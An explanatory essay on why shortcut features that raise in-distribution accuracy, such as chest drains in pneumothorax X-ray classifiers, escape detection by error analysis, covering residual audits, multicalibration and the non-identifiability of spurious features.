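# Why shortcuts that raise in-distribution accuracy leave no trace in error analysis

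## Shortcuts, held-out tests and the study of errors

Shortcut learning is a common fault of machine-learning systems in which a model bases its predictions on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data its developers collected, but not where the model is used. Developers usually look for faults through error analysis, in which they run the model on labelled examples kept out of training and search the wrong answers for a pattern. This method has difficulty detecting shortcuts because a shortcut mostly produces right answers when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

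### The chest drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Hospital archives therefore hold many X-rays of collapsed lungs with the drain already visible.

One such archive became a standard training set. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The labels cover collapsed lungs but not drains. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier already trained on this collection on the held-out X-rays. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, close to the published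 result for the same kind of model. (The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) A radiologist on the team then reviewed the mistakes and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The team therefore went through the test X-rays with collapsed lungs and labelled which ones showed a drain. Four in five did. The AUC was 0.94 for those and 0.77 for the rest.

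Other groups have found the same gap elsewhere. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained classifiers on CheXpert, another public collection, and measured 0.85 with drains against 0.77 without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested newer models that learn from images and text together, and all but one did better on images with drains. The size of the gap varies a good deal. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found only 0.840 against 0.812 for one image-text model, and warn that some of the drain labels behind these comparisons are wrong.

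This gap does not prove that the classifier uses the drain. Collapsed lungs without a drain might simply be harder to spot, perhaps because doctors leave small collapses alone. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, had the data to check this, in a set of 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital with the size of each collapse on record. In that set, 32 per cent of the collapses without a drain fell in the largest size class, against 28 per cent of those with one, so the undrained collapses were not smaller. A prototype trained on the NIH images still scored 0.601 on collapsed lungs without a drain and 0.767 on those with one. When the team compared collapsed lungs without a drain with control patients who had one, the prototype could not tell the two groups apart.

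That comparison is close to the situation in which a hospital would want the software. Rueckel and colleagues found that X-rays showing a collapsed lung waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, although reading one takes a minute or two. Software that moved suspicious images to the front of the queue could save much of that time. But the patients who need it most haven't been treated yet, so they have no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated.

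*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) reports the starkest figures. In its training set, three quarters of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and three quarters of the other images did not. A standard network trained on this set scored an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and diagnosis agreed and 0.226 where they disagreed. The second score means that in about 77 per cent of pairs, the network ranked a patient with a drain and no collapse above a patient with a collapse and no drain. Two large pre-trained medical image models did better but still fell, from about 0.9 to 0.57 and 0.64. The test set had only 100 images and the drain labels came partly from another classifier, so the second decimal place means little, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

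### Shortcuts, core features and conflict examples

Let x be the input (an X-ray), y the label and f the model. *In-distribution data* come from the same distribution as the training set. The usual held-out test split is in-distribution because developers divide one collection at random, so both parts share its regularities, including accidental ones. The relationship between features and labels may differ in data from another *environment*, such as a second hospital or a later period.

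A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training distribution but is not expected to predict it in use. A *core feature* should predict the label wherever people use the model. For a collapsed lung, the core feature is the visible gap between the lung and the chest wall, and the shortcut is the chest drain.

The word has other uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who gave the subject its name and first general account, apply it to a whole decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests and fails on others. A stricter definition of the feature itself appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about y that the core part lacks:

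P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core).

The chest drain fits the narrower definition, since a faint lung collapse is easier to identify when a drain is visible. But that definition leaves out shortcuts that merely duplicate the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. Shape alone determines the label, so position adds no information, yet the network relied on position. The broader definition covers both kinds of shortcut, and the difference between them affects what we can learn from errors.

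A *conflict example* is one on which the shortcut points to the wrong label: a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut feature through a model's performance on such examples. If we leave out patients with both lungs collapsed, the Munich set has 677 images of collapsed lungs, 170 of them without a drain, and 2,302 controls, 293 of them with one. The set therefore has 463 conflict examples in 2,979 images. A rule that labelled an image "collapsed" if it showed a drain, and "not collapsed" otherwise, would be right on the other 84 per cent without using any information about the lungs. Its AUC would be 0.81, better than the 0.726 that Rueckel and colleagues measured for the prototype on the same images.

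### Reliance and spuriousness

The drain is a problem because of one fact about the classifier and another about hospitals. The classifier's output depends on the drain, and the patients whom the hospital most wants to find will not have one.

The first is called *reliance*. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when that feature changes. One could test for it by erasing the drain from an X-ray, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and comparing the model's scores on the two versions. Reliance is a property of a particular fitted model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) explains that deleting a variable, retraining and comparing the losses does not measure how much either model relies on the variable. Because the comparison involves two models, the result describes the training algorithm. Reliance also cannot be inferred from the data alone. According to *On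 the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), how much a model relies on a feature depends on how easily the model can extract it as well as how well it predicts the label, and deeper networks show a stronger bias towards shortcuts than shallow ones.

A feature is *spurious* if its link to the label will not hold when the model is used. The older statistical sense of the word, correlation without causation, is a poor guide to what will fail. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both follow the moon, so one could predict the tide from the light quite well for as long as there is a moon. They surveyed the machine-learning literature and report that very few papers rely on a causal definition. Researchers mostly judge a correlation by whether it bears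 on the task, carries over to new data, resembles what a person would use, or causes harm.

The same feature can therefore be spurious for one purpose and sound for another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat. Similarly, if a hospital wanted the collapsed-lung classifier only to retrieve old cases from the archive that supplied its training data, the drain would be good evidence, even though the classifier's weights, scores and reliance on the drain would be unchanged. A feature can also be spurious for the intended use but do no harm, because it has no effect on the model's output.

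### Error analysis and its two forms

In error analysis, someone collects a model's mistakes, sorts them into groups, names what the members of each group have in common, and then tries to repair the model. The drain study went as far as naming what the mistakes had in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the procedure error auditing and warn that it depends on an auditor who can recognise the pattern, and that it may miss rare groups. The standard approach in medicine is to divide the validation data by recorded attributes and compare results. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that this approach cannot detect failures tied to attributes that nobody recorded. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to repair a model, which are to change the training data or to retrain with a method that protects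 the weak group.

Under this practice lie two different calculations.

*Error slicing* looks for a group of examples on which the model does badly. Let err be the model's error rate on all the data and err(G) its error rate within a group G. Then G is an *error slice* if

err(G) > err + ε

for some margin ε that the analyst chooses, and if a person can describe what its members share. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare G with the examples outside it and, in their experiments with trained models, set the margin at ten percentage points of accuracy. The two comparisons always agree on the direction, for if G makes up a share p of the data, then err(G) − err equals (1 − p) times the difference between G and the rest. Two details of their definition deserve notice. It assumes that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. And it allows a group to depend on the label as well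 as the input, so that "collapsed lungs without drains" is a legitimate slice, although nobody could pick out its members from the X-rays without knowing the diagnosis. When the groups are not known in advance, analysts can turn to slice discovery methods, algorithms that search for them; Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, recovered the drain shortcut with one.

*Residual analysis* works with the model's predicted probability instead of its final verdict. The residual of an example is y − f(x). If the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.7, the residual is 0.3 when the lung has collapsed (y = 1) and −0.7 when it has not (y = 0). The analyst looks for a feature g(x), such as the patient's age or the make of the scanner, for which

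Cov(g(x), y − f(x)) ≠ 0.

A positive value means the model's probabilities tend to be too low where g is high. The natural comparison is with the *best in-distribution predictor*, f*(x) = E[y | x], which gives the true average label for each input under the training distribution.

The two forms can give different results. Suppose a batch of X-rays is so blurred that nobody can tell which lungs have collapsed, and half of them have. A model that gives each one a probability of 0.5 will be wrong on about half, so the batch is an error slice. Yet its average residual is zero, so residual analysis shows nothing to correct. Residual analysis can also use less information, because g depends only on the input, while the definition of a slice can include the label.

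### The thesis

The claim is that if a shortcut raises a model's accuracy on in-distribution data, analyzing the model's errors on that data will not reveal the shortcut. In the strict version, no error slice and no correlation with the residuals points to the shortcut feature. In the weaker version, there is a trace, but it is too small to distinguish from chance or too ambiguous to act on, because a harmless explanation fits it equally well.

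The drain classifier is a counterexample to the strict version if that version is a claim about every model and every test set. Its shortcut helped on the held-out data, and a radiologist found it by reading through the errors. This was possible because one collapsed lung in five had no drain, and because a radiologist knows what a drain is for. If only one in five hundred had lacked a drain, the radiologist would have had almost no such errors to find. The weaker version is easier to defend, even here. A list of missed lungs without drains would look much the same if those lungs were merely harder to read, and that explanation became unlikely only with the size records from Munich.

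## The argument from residuals: a well-fitted model's errors do not point to the features it uses

As far as residuals go, the strict version of the thesis does hold for the model that training is supposed to produce. Write X for the whole input, C for the core feature, S for the shortcut and Y for the label. The argument needs these premises:

- The shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, so E[Y | C, S] differs from E[Y | C] for some inputs.
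- Training finds the best in-distribution predictor, f*(x) = E[Y | X = x].
- The analyst computes the residuals on data from the training distribution.

Now let g be any function of the input. If we average first over examples that share the same input, and then over inputs,

E[(Y − f*(X)) g(X)] = E[(E[Y | X] − f*(X)) g(X)] = 0,

because the inner bracket is zero for every input. Setting g = 1 shows that the mean residual is zero too, so the covariance between g and the residuals is also zero.

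The function g can be anything an analyst could compute from an X-ray, such as whether it shows a drain, how bright it is, or a texture that has no name. In the Munich set, 800 images show a drain, and 507 of those (63 per cent) show a collapsed lung. A model that had learned the frequencies in that set would give the images with drains an average probability of collapsed lung of 0.63. Its predictions would be too high for some images and too low for others, but these errors would cancel out, and a plot of residuals against drains would be flat.

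The proof uses only the premises about training and about the analyst's data. The premise about S guarantees that f* relies on the shortcut, because it implies that the output of f* changes with S for some values of C.

Linear regression is a simple case of the same result. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, note that a linear model can make its residuals orthogonal to every column it was fitted on, including columns that mark group membership. Least squares does this by construction on the training data. If "drain visible" is one of the columns, the training residuals will not correlate with it, whether or not the model should use it.

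### A model that ignores the shortcut

Suppose a careful developer keeps S away from the model and obtains h(C) = E[Y | C], the best prediction from the core feature alone. The residuals of this model usually do correlate with the shortcut:

Cov(S, Y − h(C)) = E[Cov(Y, S | C)].

When C is fixed, the prediction is constant, so any covariance between S and the residual must come from the covariance between S and Y. In the collapsed-lung example, this covariance reflects how well a drain predicts a collapse among X-rays whose lungs look alike.

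The model also has a larger squared error than f*. Its residual is the sum of Y − f*(X) and f*(X) − h(C). The second part is a function of the input, so by the proof above it is uncorrelated with the first, and the squared errors simply add:

E[(Y − h(C))²] − E[(Y − f*(X))²] = E[Var(f*(X) | C)].

The right-hand side measures how much the best predictor's output varies among inputs with the same core feature. It is positive whenever S adds information.

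The residuals' covariance with S can be zero by coincidence, for example if drains were evidence of a collapse in one kind of patient and evidence against it in another. But an analyst who tried g = f* − h would still find a correlation, because the covariance of g with the residuals equals the extra squared error.

Residual analysis therefore wrongly favors the model that uses the shortcut over the one that ignores it, and the obvious way to fix the flagged model is to give it access to the shortcut. No other design avoids this, because f* is the only predictor that passes for every g. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, state the same fact in terms of calibration, the agreement between predictions and average outcomes. Only the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is f*, is calibrated for every individual.

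A simulation by Ye and Li shows the effect on fitted models. The simulated outcome depended on five continuous variables and two yes-or-no attributes, labelled gender and ethnicity for illustration. When Ye and Li withheld the two attributes from a linear model, its average errors within the groups grew. An auditor with access to the attributes would have recommended putting them back.

### Shape and colour

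*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, using images of handwritten digits in one of two colours. We code shape and colour as 0 or 1 and assume the two labels are equally common. Shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time and colour 85 per cent, independently of each other given the label. We treat shape as the core feature and colour as the shortcut, although the same numbers also fit the reverse.

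Bayes' rule gives the frequency of label 1 for each kind of image. When shape and colour are both 1, for instance, labels 1 and 0 have weights 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so 94.4 per cent of such images have label 1.

| Shape | Colour | Share of images | Frequency of label 1 | Shape-only prediction | Shape-only mean residual | Mean residual of f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
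| 1 | 1 | 33.75% | 0.944 | 0.75 | +0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 16.25% | 0.346 | 0.75 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 16.25% | 0.654 | 0.25 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 33.75% | 0.056 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |

The frequency of label 1 exceeds one half exactly when colour is 1. The best classifier therefore follows colour on every image and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, while a classifier that follows shape is wrong 25 per cent of the time. Shape still affects the probabilities of f*, but never enough to change the predicted label.

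The shape-only model's residuals have a covariance of 0.131 with colour, and its squared error is 0.188, compared with 0.109 for f*. It is the worse model by every measure available on this data, and judging by its residuals, it should use colour.

If colour later matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, the classifier that follows colour drops to 10 per cent accuracy, while the one that follows shape stays at 75 per cent. Lin and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions. A network trained in the ordinary way was 86.4 per cent accurate on the training data and 14.5 per cent accurate after the change. A network that could use only shape was 75.2 per cent accurate on the training data and 72.1 per cent accurate after the change.

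A network that had learned only colour would give a probability of 0.85 to every image with colour 1 and 0.15 to the rest. Its residuals would average zero for each colour but would correlate with shape. Among images with colour 1, the mean residual would be +0.09 for shape 1 and −0.20 for shape 0. An analyst would correctly conclude that the network does not use shape and might add it, but the result would be f*, which still follows colour on every image. Residuals can reveal a feature that a model has left out, but not one that it has used as fully as the data support, because they average zero at each value of that feature.

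### Auditing with a trained learner

An analyst who picks g by hand may overlook the right one. The strongest form of residual analysis hands the choice to a learning algorithm. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a model multiaccurate for a class of functions if, for every function c in the class,

E[c(X) (f(X) − Y)] ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. If the class contains the indicator of a group and its negative, the condition says that the model's predictions are not biased by more than α up or down on that group.

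To audit a model, Kim and colleagues compute its residuals on a fresh labelled sample and train a second, simpler model, the auditor, to predict them from the input. The first model fails the audit if the auditor's predictions correlate with the residuals on the wider data by more than a threshold α. This doesn't require naming the groups beforehand. Using ridge regression and decision trees as auditors, they found biases in a gender classifier without giving the auditors the sensitive attributes as inputs. The audit worked better when the auditor used image representations from a separately trained encoder than when it used the classifier's own internal representation.

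The best in-distribution predictor passes every audit of this kind, however good the auditor's algorithm or large the sample, because whatever the auditor learns is a function of the input, and the proof covers all such functions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter condition called multicalibration, which requires the residuals to average to zero among the examples in each group that received the same prediction. The paper likewise observes that the predictor that gives the true probabilities satisfies this condition for every collection of groups.

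Kim and colleagues could still find patterns in the residuals because their method does not assume that the audit data resemble the training data. For models trained on data in which some groups are scarce, they recommend an audit sample that represents the real population or deliberately includes more of those groups. Such a sample can violate the premise about the analyst's data. In the colour example, if the audit sample came from the later period, in which colour matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, f* would have a mean residual of −0.69 on images with shape and colour both 1.

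On in-distribution data, the repair that follows an audit can even introduce the shortcut. Kim and colleagues correct a failing model by adjusting its predictions in the direction the auditor has found, and then audit it again. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) use a similar correction to prove that any residual correlation can be used to lower the loss. If a function c with values between −1 and 1 satisfies E[c(X)(Y − f(X))] = γ, adding γc(X) to the prediction reduces the squared error by at least γ². For the shape-only model, with colour coded as −1 and 1, γ is 0.26. A single correction, which adds colour to the model, therefore removes at least 0.069 of the 0.079 by which its squared error exceeds the minimum.

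A model can pass these audits and still have unequal error rates, as with the blurred X-rays. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine someone forecasting the chance of rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is 0.8 for every day in the first city and 0.2 for every day in the second. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the mean residual is zero in both. Yet on dry days the forecast was too high by 0.8 in the first city and by only 0.2 in the second. If the forecaster had to answer yes or no, they would be wrong on every dry day in the first city and on none in the second.

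The orthogonality proof does not rule out error slices, because they may depend on the label. In the colour example, the best classifier's mistakes are all conflict examples.

### When training falls short of the best predictor

Real training does not reach f* exactly. How close it comes decides how much of the argument carries over to actual models.

Błasiok and colleagues give the most general reason to expect a good approximation. Suppose a network with n units has nearly the lowest squared error possible at its size, and an auditing network with k units finds a correlation in its residuals. Combining the two gives a better network with only slightly more than n + k units. But the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below zero, so it can't keep falling by a noticeable amount every time the network grows. For all but a limited number of sizes n, then, no auditing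 network of size k can find a correlation in the residuals of a network that has nearly minimized the loss. The result does not require the network to be near f*.

The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds such a network or how much data it needs, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as if it did. They also point out that the result can fail for weak models such as logistic regression, where the model with the lowest loss need not even be calibrated.

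Experiments give mixed results on whether ordinary training produces multicalibrated predictions. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, trained models on tables, images and text, and report that ordinary loss minimization often failed to do so. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests were often more accurate than linear models overall but could have larger biases within groups. By contrast, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks on which ordinary calibrated training did better than setting data aside for a later correction. An audit may also find no miscalibration because the auditor is too weak to detect it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing model can be computationally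 harder than learning a multicalibrated one.

Trained models do leave residuals, and some may involve the shortcut. A network in the colour example might give 0.99 to every image with colour 1 and 0.01 to the rest. The true frequencies are 0.85 and 0.15, so its mean residual is −0.14 for colour 1 and +0.14 for colour 0. An auditor would notice this, and a correction would make the network less confident in colour. But the correction would only move the predictions to 0.85 and 0.15, as the training data justify, and colour would still determine every classification.

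Gradient training can produce excess reliance on a shortcut even when the core feature completely determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, explain this with linear classifiers and pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. At the start of training every example has about the same loss, so the first steps increase the weight on the background in proportion to how often it agrees with the label. Later steps correct this only slowly, because by then the model fits the data well and the gradients are tiny. The influence of the background relative to the animal's shape shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires extending training from t to roughly t².

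They confirmed the effect in neural networks by duplicating images in which an added feature agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, yet the networks became more vulnerable to changes in that feature. A second cause is that fitting many examples through the core feature requires larger weights than fitting a few. A classifier that uses the background for the majority and the core feature for the exceptions can therefore have smaller weights, and training tends to favour such solutions.

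This excess does leave a residual, but an analyst can see it only by looking at S and the core feature together. In logistic regression, the gradient for the weight on S is the average of S times the residual. Once that weight has settled, this average is close to zero, so a plot of residuals against S alone shows next to nothing. In the simplest case that Nagarajan and colleagues study, if the background agrees with the label nine times in ten, the predicted probability is about nine times further from the truth on examples where the two disagree than on the others. The model may still classify every example correctly, in which case a list of its mistakes would be empty.

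### Shortcuts that hardly affect accuracy

The argument so far has assumed that the shortcut adds information. When it merely duplicates the core features, f* has no need of it, and whether it helps or hurts depends on what the training data happened to contain. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a regression on three core features:

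y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Suppose training produces the model that fits this example exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, that model has a weight of 2 on z₁. With s, it has a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum from 4 to 2. Substituting the formula for s turns the second model's prediction into 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its effective weight on z₂ is exactly right, although z₂ never varied in training, and its effective weight on z₃ has the wrong sign.

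Removing s therefore raises the error on data that vary mostly in z₂ and lowers it on data that vary mostly in z₃. If all three features vary independently with a variance of 1, the squared error is 16 for the model with s and 8 for the model without it. The residuals of the model with s have a covariance of −8 with s, while those of the other model have a covariance of zero. In this case an auditor would flag the right model, because the shortcut adds no information and the model relies on it only because of a lack of data.

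Khani and Liang also trained classifiers on three real or partly artificial data sets, with only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples each. In the first task, the classifier had to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and a separate input recorded whether they wore earrings. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, celebrities with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. In the second, the network had to read the left digit of a pair, and the right digit matched it nine times in ten. In the third, the classifier had to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut was words for social identities.

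| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy with shortcut | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with shortcut, set to its worst value for each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left digit | Right digit | 92.7% | 92.1% | 47.3% |
| Lipstick | Earrings | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |
| Toxic comments | Identity terms | 90.1% | 89.0% | 74.9% |

The shortcut raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less in each task, but changing it lowered accuracy by 15 to 45 points. A shortcut's benefit on held-out data is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a model relies on it. Averages also hide gains for some groups and losses for others. Removing the earrings input raised accuracy from 33.3 to 59.1 per cent among the few celebrities who wore earrings but no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0 to 84.1 per cent among those who wore both. In the digit task, the overall gap narrowed as the training set grew, which is consistent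 with the limited-data explanation. Khani and Liang prove that removing the shortcut can still raise or lower the error when the data are balanced so that the shortcut and the label are independent.

A network can also learn a shortcut from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a handful of images of one class in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose noticeably. With the most effective pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, one to three altered training images were enough for the network to learn the connection. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, but accuracy fell sharply when every test image carried the pattern.

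A shortcut that appears in very few training images has a negligible effect on in-distribution accuracy, so it falls outside the thesis, but error analysis is even less likely to find it. If three of 60,000 training images contain the pattern, a test set of 10,000 images from the same source would contain an average of 0.5 images with it.

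## The argument from identification: the same data fit two accounts of which feature is spurious

The argument from residuals depends on how closely a model approaches the best in-distribution predictor. The argument from identification applies to any model, however accurate, because we cannot tell from a sample of one distribution which of two predictive features will keep its relation to the label in other distributions.

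### Two worlds with the same data

In the coloured digits from the last section, shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time and colour matches it 85 per cent. Lin and colleagues describe two processes that produce exactly these data. Each process mixes two environments in equal parts.

In the "shape world", shape is the core feature. A fair coin determines the shape, and the label copies the shape with probability 0.75. The colour copies the label with a probability that depends on the environment. In the "colour world", the coin determines the colour, the label copies the colour with probability 0.85, and the shape copies the label with a probability that depends on the environment.

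| World | Feature | Matches label in environment 1 | Matches label in environment 2 | Matches label in pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape world | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape world | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour world | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour world | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Someone who receives the pooled images without a record of which environment each came from sees only the last column. In the pooled images, each combination of features is also equally common in both worlds. In the shape world, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of the images from one environment and 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5 per cent from the other, an average of 63.75 per cent. In the colour world, the figures are 68 and 59.5 per cent, which also average 63.75 per cent.

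A classifier that follows colour is wrong on 15 per cent of the pooled images, and in three quarters of those mistakes the shape indicates the right label. An analyst would see the same list of mistakes in both worlds. In the shape world, the analyst would be right to conclude that colour had misled the model. That conclusion would be wrong in the colour world, where the mistakes are noise because the label departed at random from colour, the feature that normally decides it. A developer who switched the model to shape in that world would make it worse on today's data and much worse on future data.

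The argument holds for any classifier. Any quantity that an analyst computes from a sample and a model trained on it has the same distribution in both worlds, because the data distribution, the training algorithm and any random seeds are the same. If a procedure labels colour as the shortcut with probability p in the shape world, where that answer is correct, it also does so with probability p in the colour world, where that answer is wrong. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so no procedure can beat a coin toss in both, however large the sample.

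T could be an error rate, an error slice, a correlation with the residuals, or all of the model's weights. It could also be the change in the model's output when someone recolours an image, which directly measures reliance on colour. An analyst can establish in either world that the model uses colour, but the data cannot show that it should not.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity in the digits arises more generally. They assume that the input is a reversible mixture of stable features X_v, which are the direct causes of the label, and spurious features X_s. They also assume that the label is a function of X_v and independent noise, and that the training data pool several environments with no record of which one each example came from. Their only other condition is that the joint probability P(X_s, Y) is not zero. Under these conditions, there is always a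 rival set of "stable" features that includes some of the spurious ones and generates the same distribution of inputs and labels.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. One can factor a joint distribution in any order, so

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) P(Y | X_s) P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The right-hand side is a recipe for making the data: draw the spurious feature, then draw the label given that feature, then draw the feature that used to be stable. To put the recipe into the required form of a function plus independent noise, Lin and colleagues draw a number η uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

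Y′ = F⁻¹(η),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the label given X_s. This gives Y′ exactly the right distribution. The same step with a second random number produces the old stable feature. In the new account the spurious feature causes the label. If there are several stable features, swapping one of them is enough.

The theorem guarantees that a rival account exists, but that account may be absurd. For chest X-rays, it would be that the drain determines whether the lung has collapsed. Any doctor would reject this because of what doctors know about drains, but the images and labels alone would not rule it out.

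Part of this result follows almost immediately from the definition of a shortcut, since the training sample contains no data from the distribution in use. The theorem also shows that the result holds even when the training data mix several environments and some stable mechanism runs through them all.

### The digits reversed

Lin and colleagues also built both worlds as image datasets. The shape world is Colored MNIST, a standard test for methods designed to ignore shortcuts. For the colour world they made a reversed version, MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label and the digit's shape is the shortcut. In both datasets, the shortcut matched the label in only 10 per cent of test images.

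They compared ordinary training with three methods designed to avoid shortcuts. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, so it requires knowing which environment each example comes from. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) and learning from failure (LfF) don't require that information and use the behaviour of a first model instead.

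| Method | Knows the environments | Shape world, training | Shape world, test | Colour world, training | Colour world, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Each of the three methods without environment labels has nearly the same training accuracy in both worlds, because the pooled data are the same. Their test accuracies differ by 49 to 66 percentage points, depending on which world the experimenters chose. Ordinary training does well where colour is the core feature, and EIIL does well where colour is the shortcut. IRM is the only method in the table whose training accuracy differs between the worlds, because it is the only one that is given different information in each.

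### Learning from a first model's mistakes

EIIL and LfF turn error analysis into an algorithm, which makes their failures instructive.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start with an ordinary model and sort the training examples into two groups so that examples with the same prediction have very different average labels in the two groups. An invariant learner such as IRM then treats the groups as environments. If the first model relies only on the shortcut, the sharpest split puts the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label in one group and those where it conflicts in the other. In the digits example, the second group consists of the colour-following model's mistakes. Colour is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both, so the invariant learner drops colour.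 The calculation is the same in the colour world, so the learner drops colour there too.

The method therefore depends on a first model that has learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise, the share of labels that contradicted the digits' shapes, while keeping colour as the shortcut. EIIL matched or beat IRM given the true environments when label noise was above 20 per cent. Below 10 per cent, shape predicted the labels better than colour did, so the first model learned shape, and EIIL failed while ordinary training succeeded. EIIL worked at every noise level when the first model was hand-coded to use colour, but a developer would need to know the shortcut already to write such a model.

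Lin and colleagues trace the problem to letting the algorithm use the label to sort examples. Such an algorithm can make any imperfect feature look unstable, including the core feature, by separating the examples where the feature agrees with the label from those where it does not. They found EIIL unpredictable on practical tasks. It raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.8 per cent when a land-cover classifier was applied to a new continent, but doubled the error when a model trained on the prices of older houses was used to predict the prices of newer ones.

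*Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. It trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that emphasises examples that are already easy for it, and the second gives most weight to examples that are hard for the first. Nam and colleagues have good evidence that harmful shortcuts are often easier to learn. They trained networks on digits of which 99 per cent had the usual colour for their class, and tested them on digits with evenly mixed colours. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3 per cent, against 96.4 per cent after training on evenly mixed data. Networks trained to name the colour scored 99.97 per cent, so the correlated shapes did not harm their accuracy. LfF raised accuracy on the digit task to 74.0 per cent.

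This evidence shows that networks prefer easy features, but it doesn't show that easy features are spurious. In the colour world, the easy feature is the one to keep, and LfF scores about six points below ordinary training.

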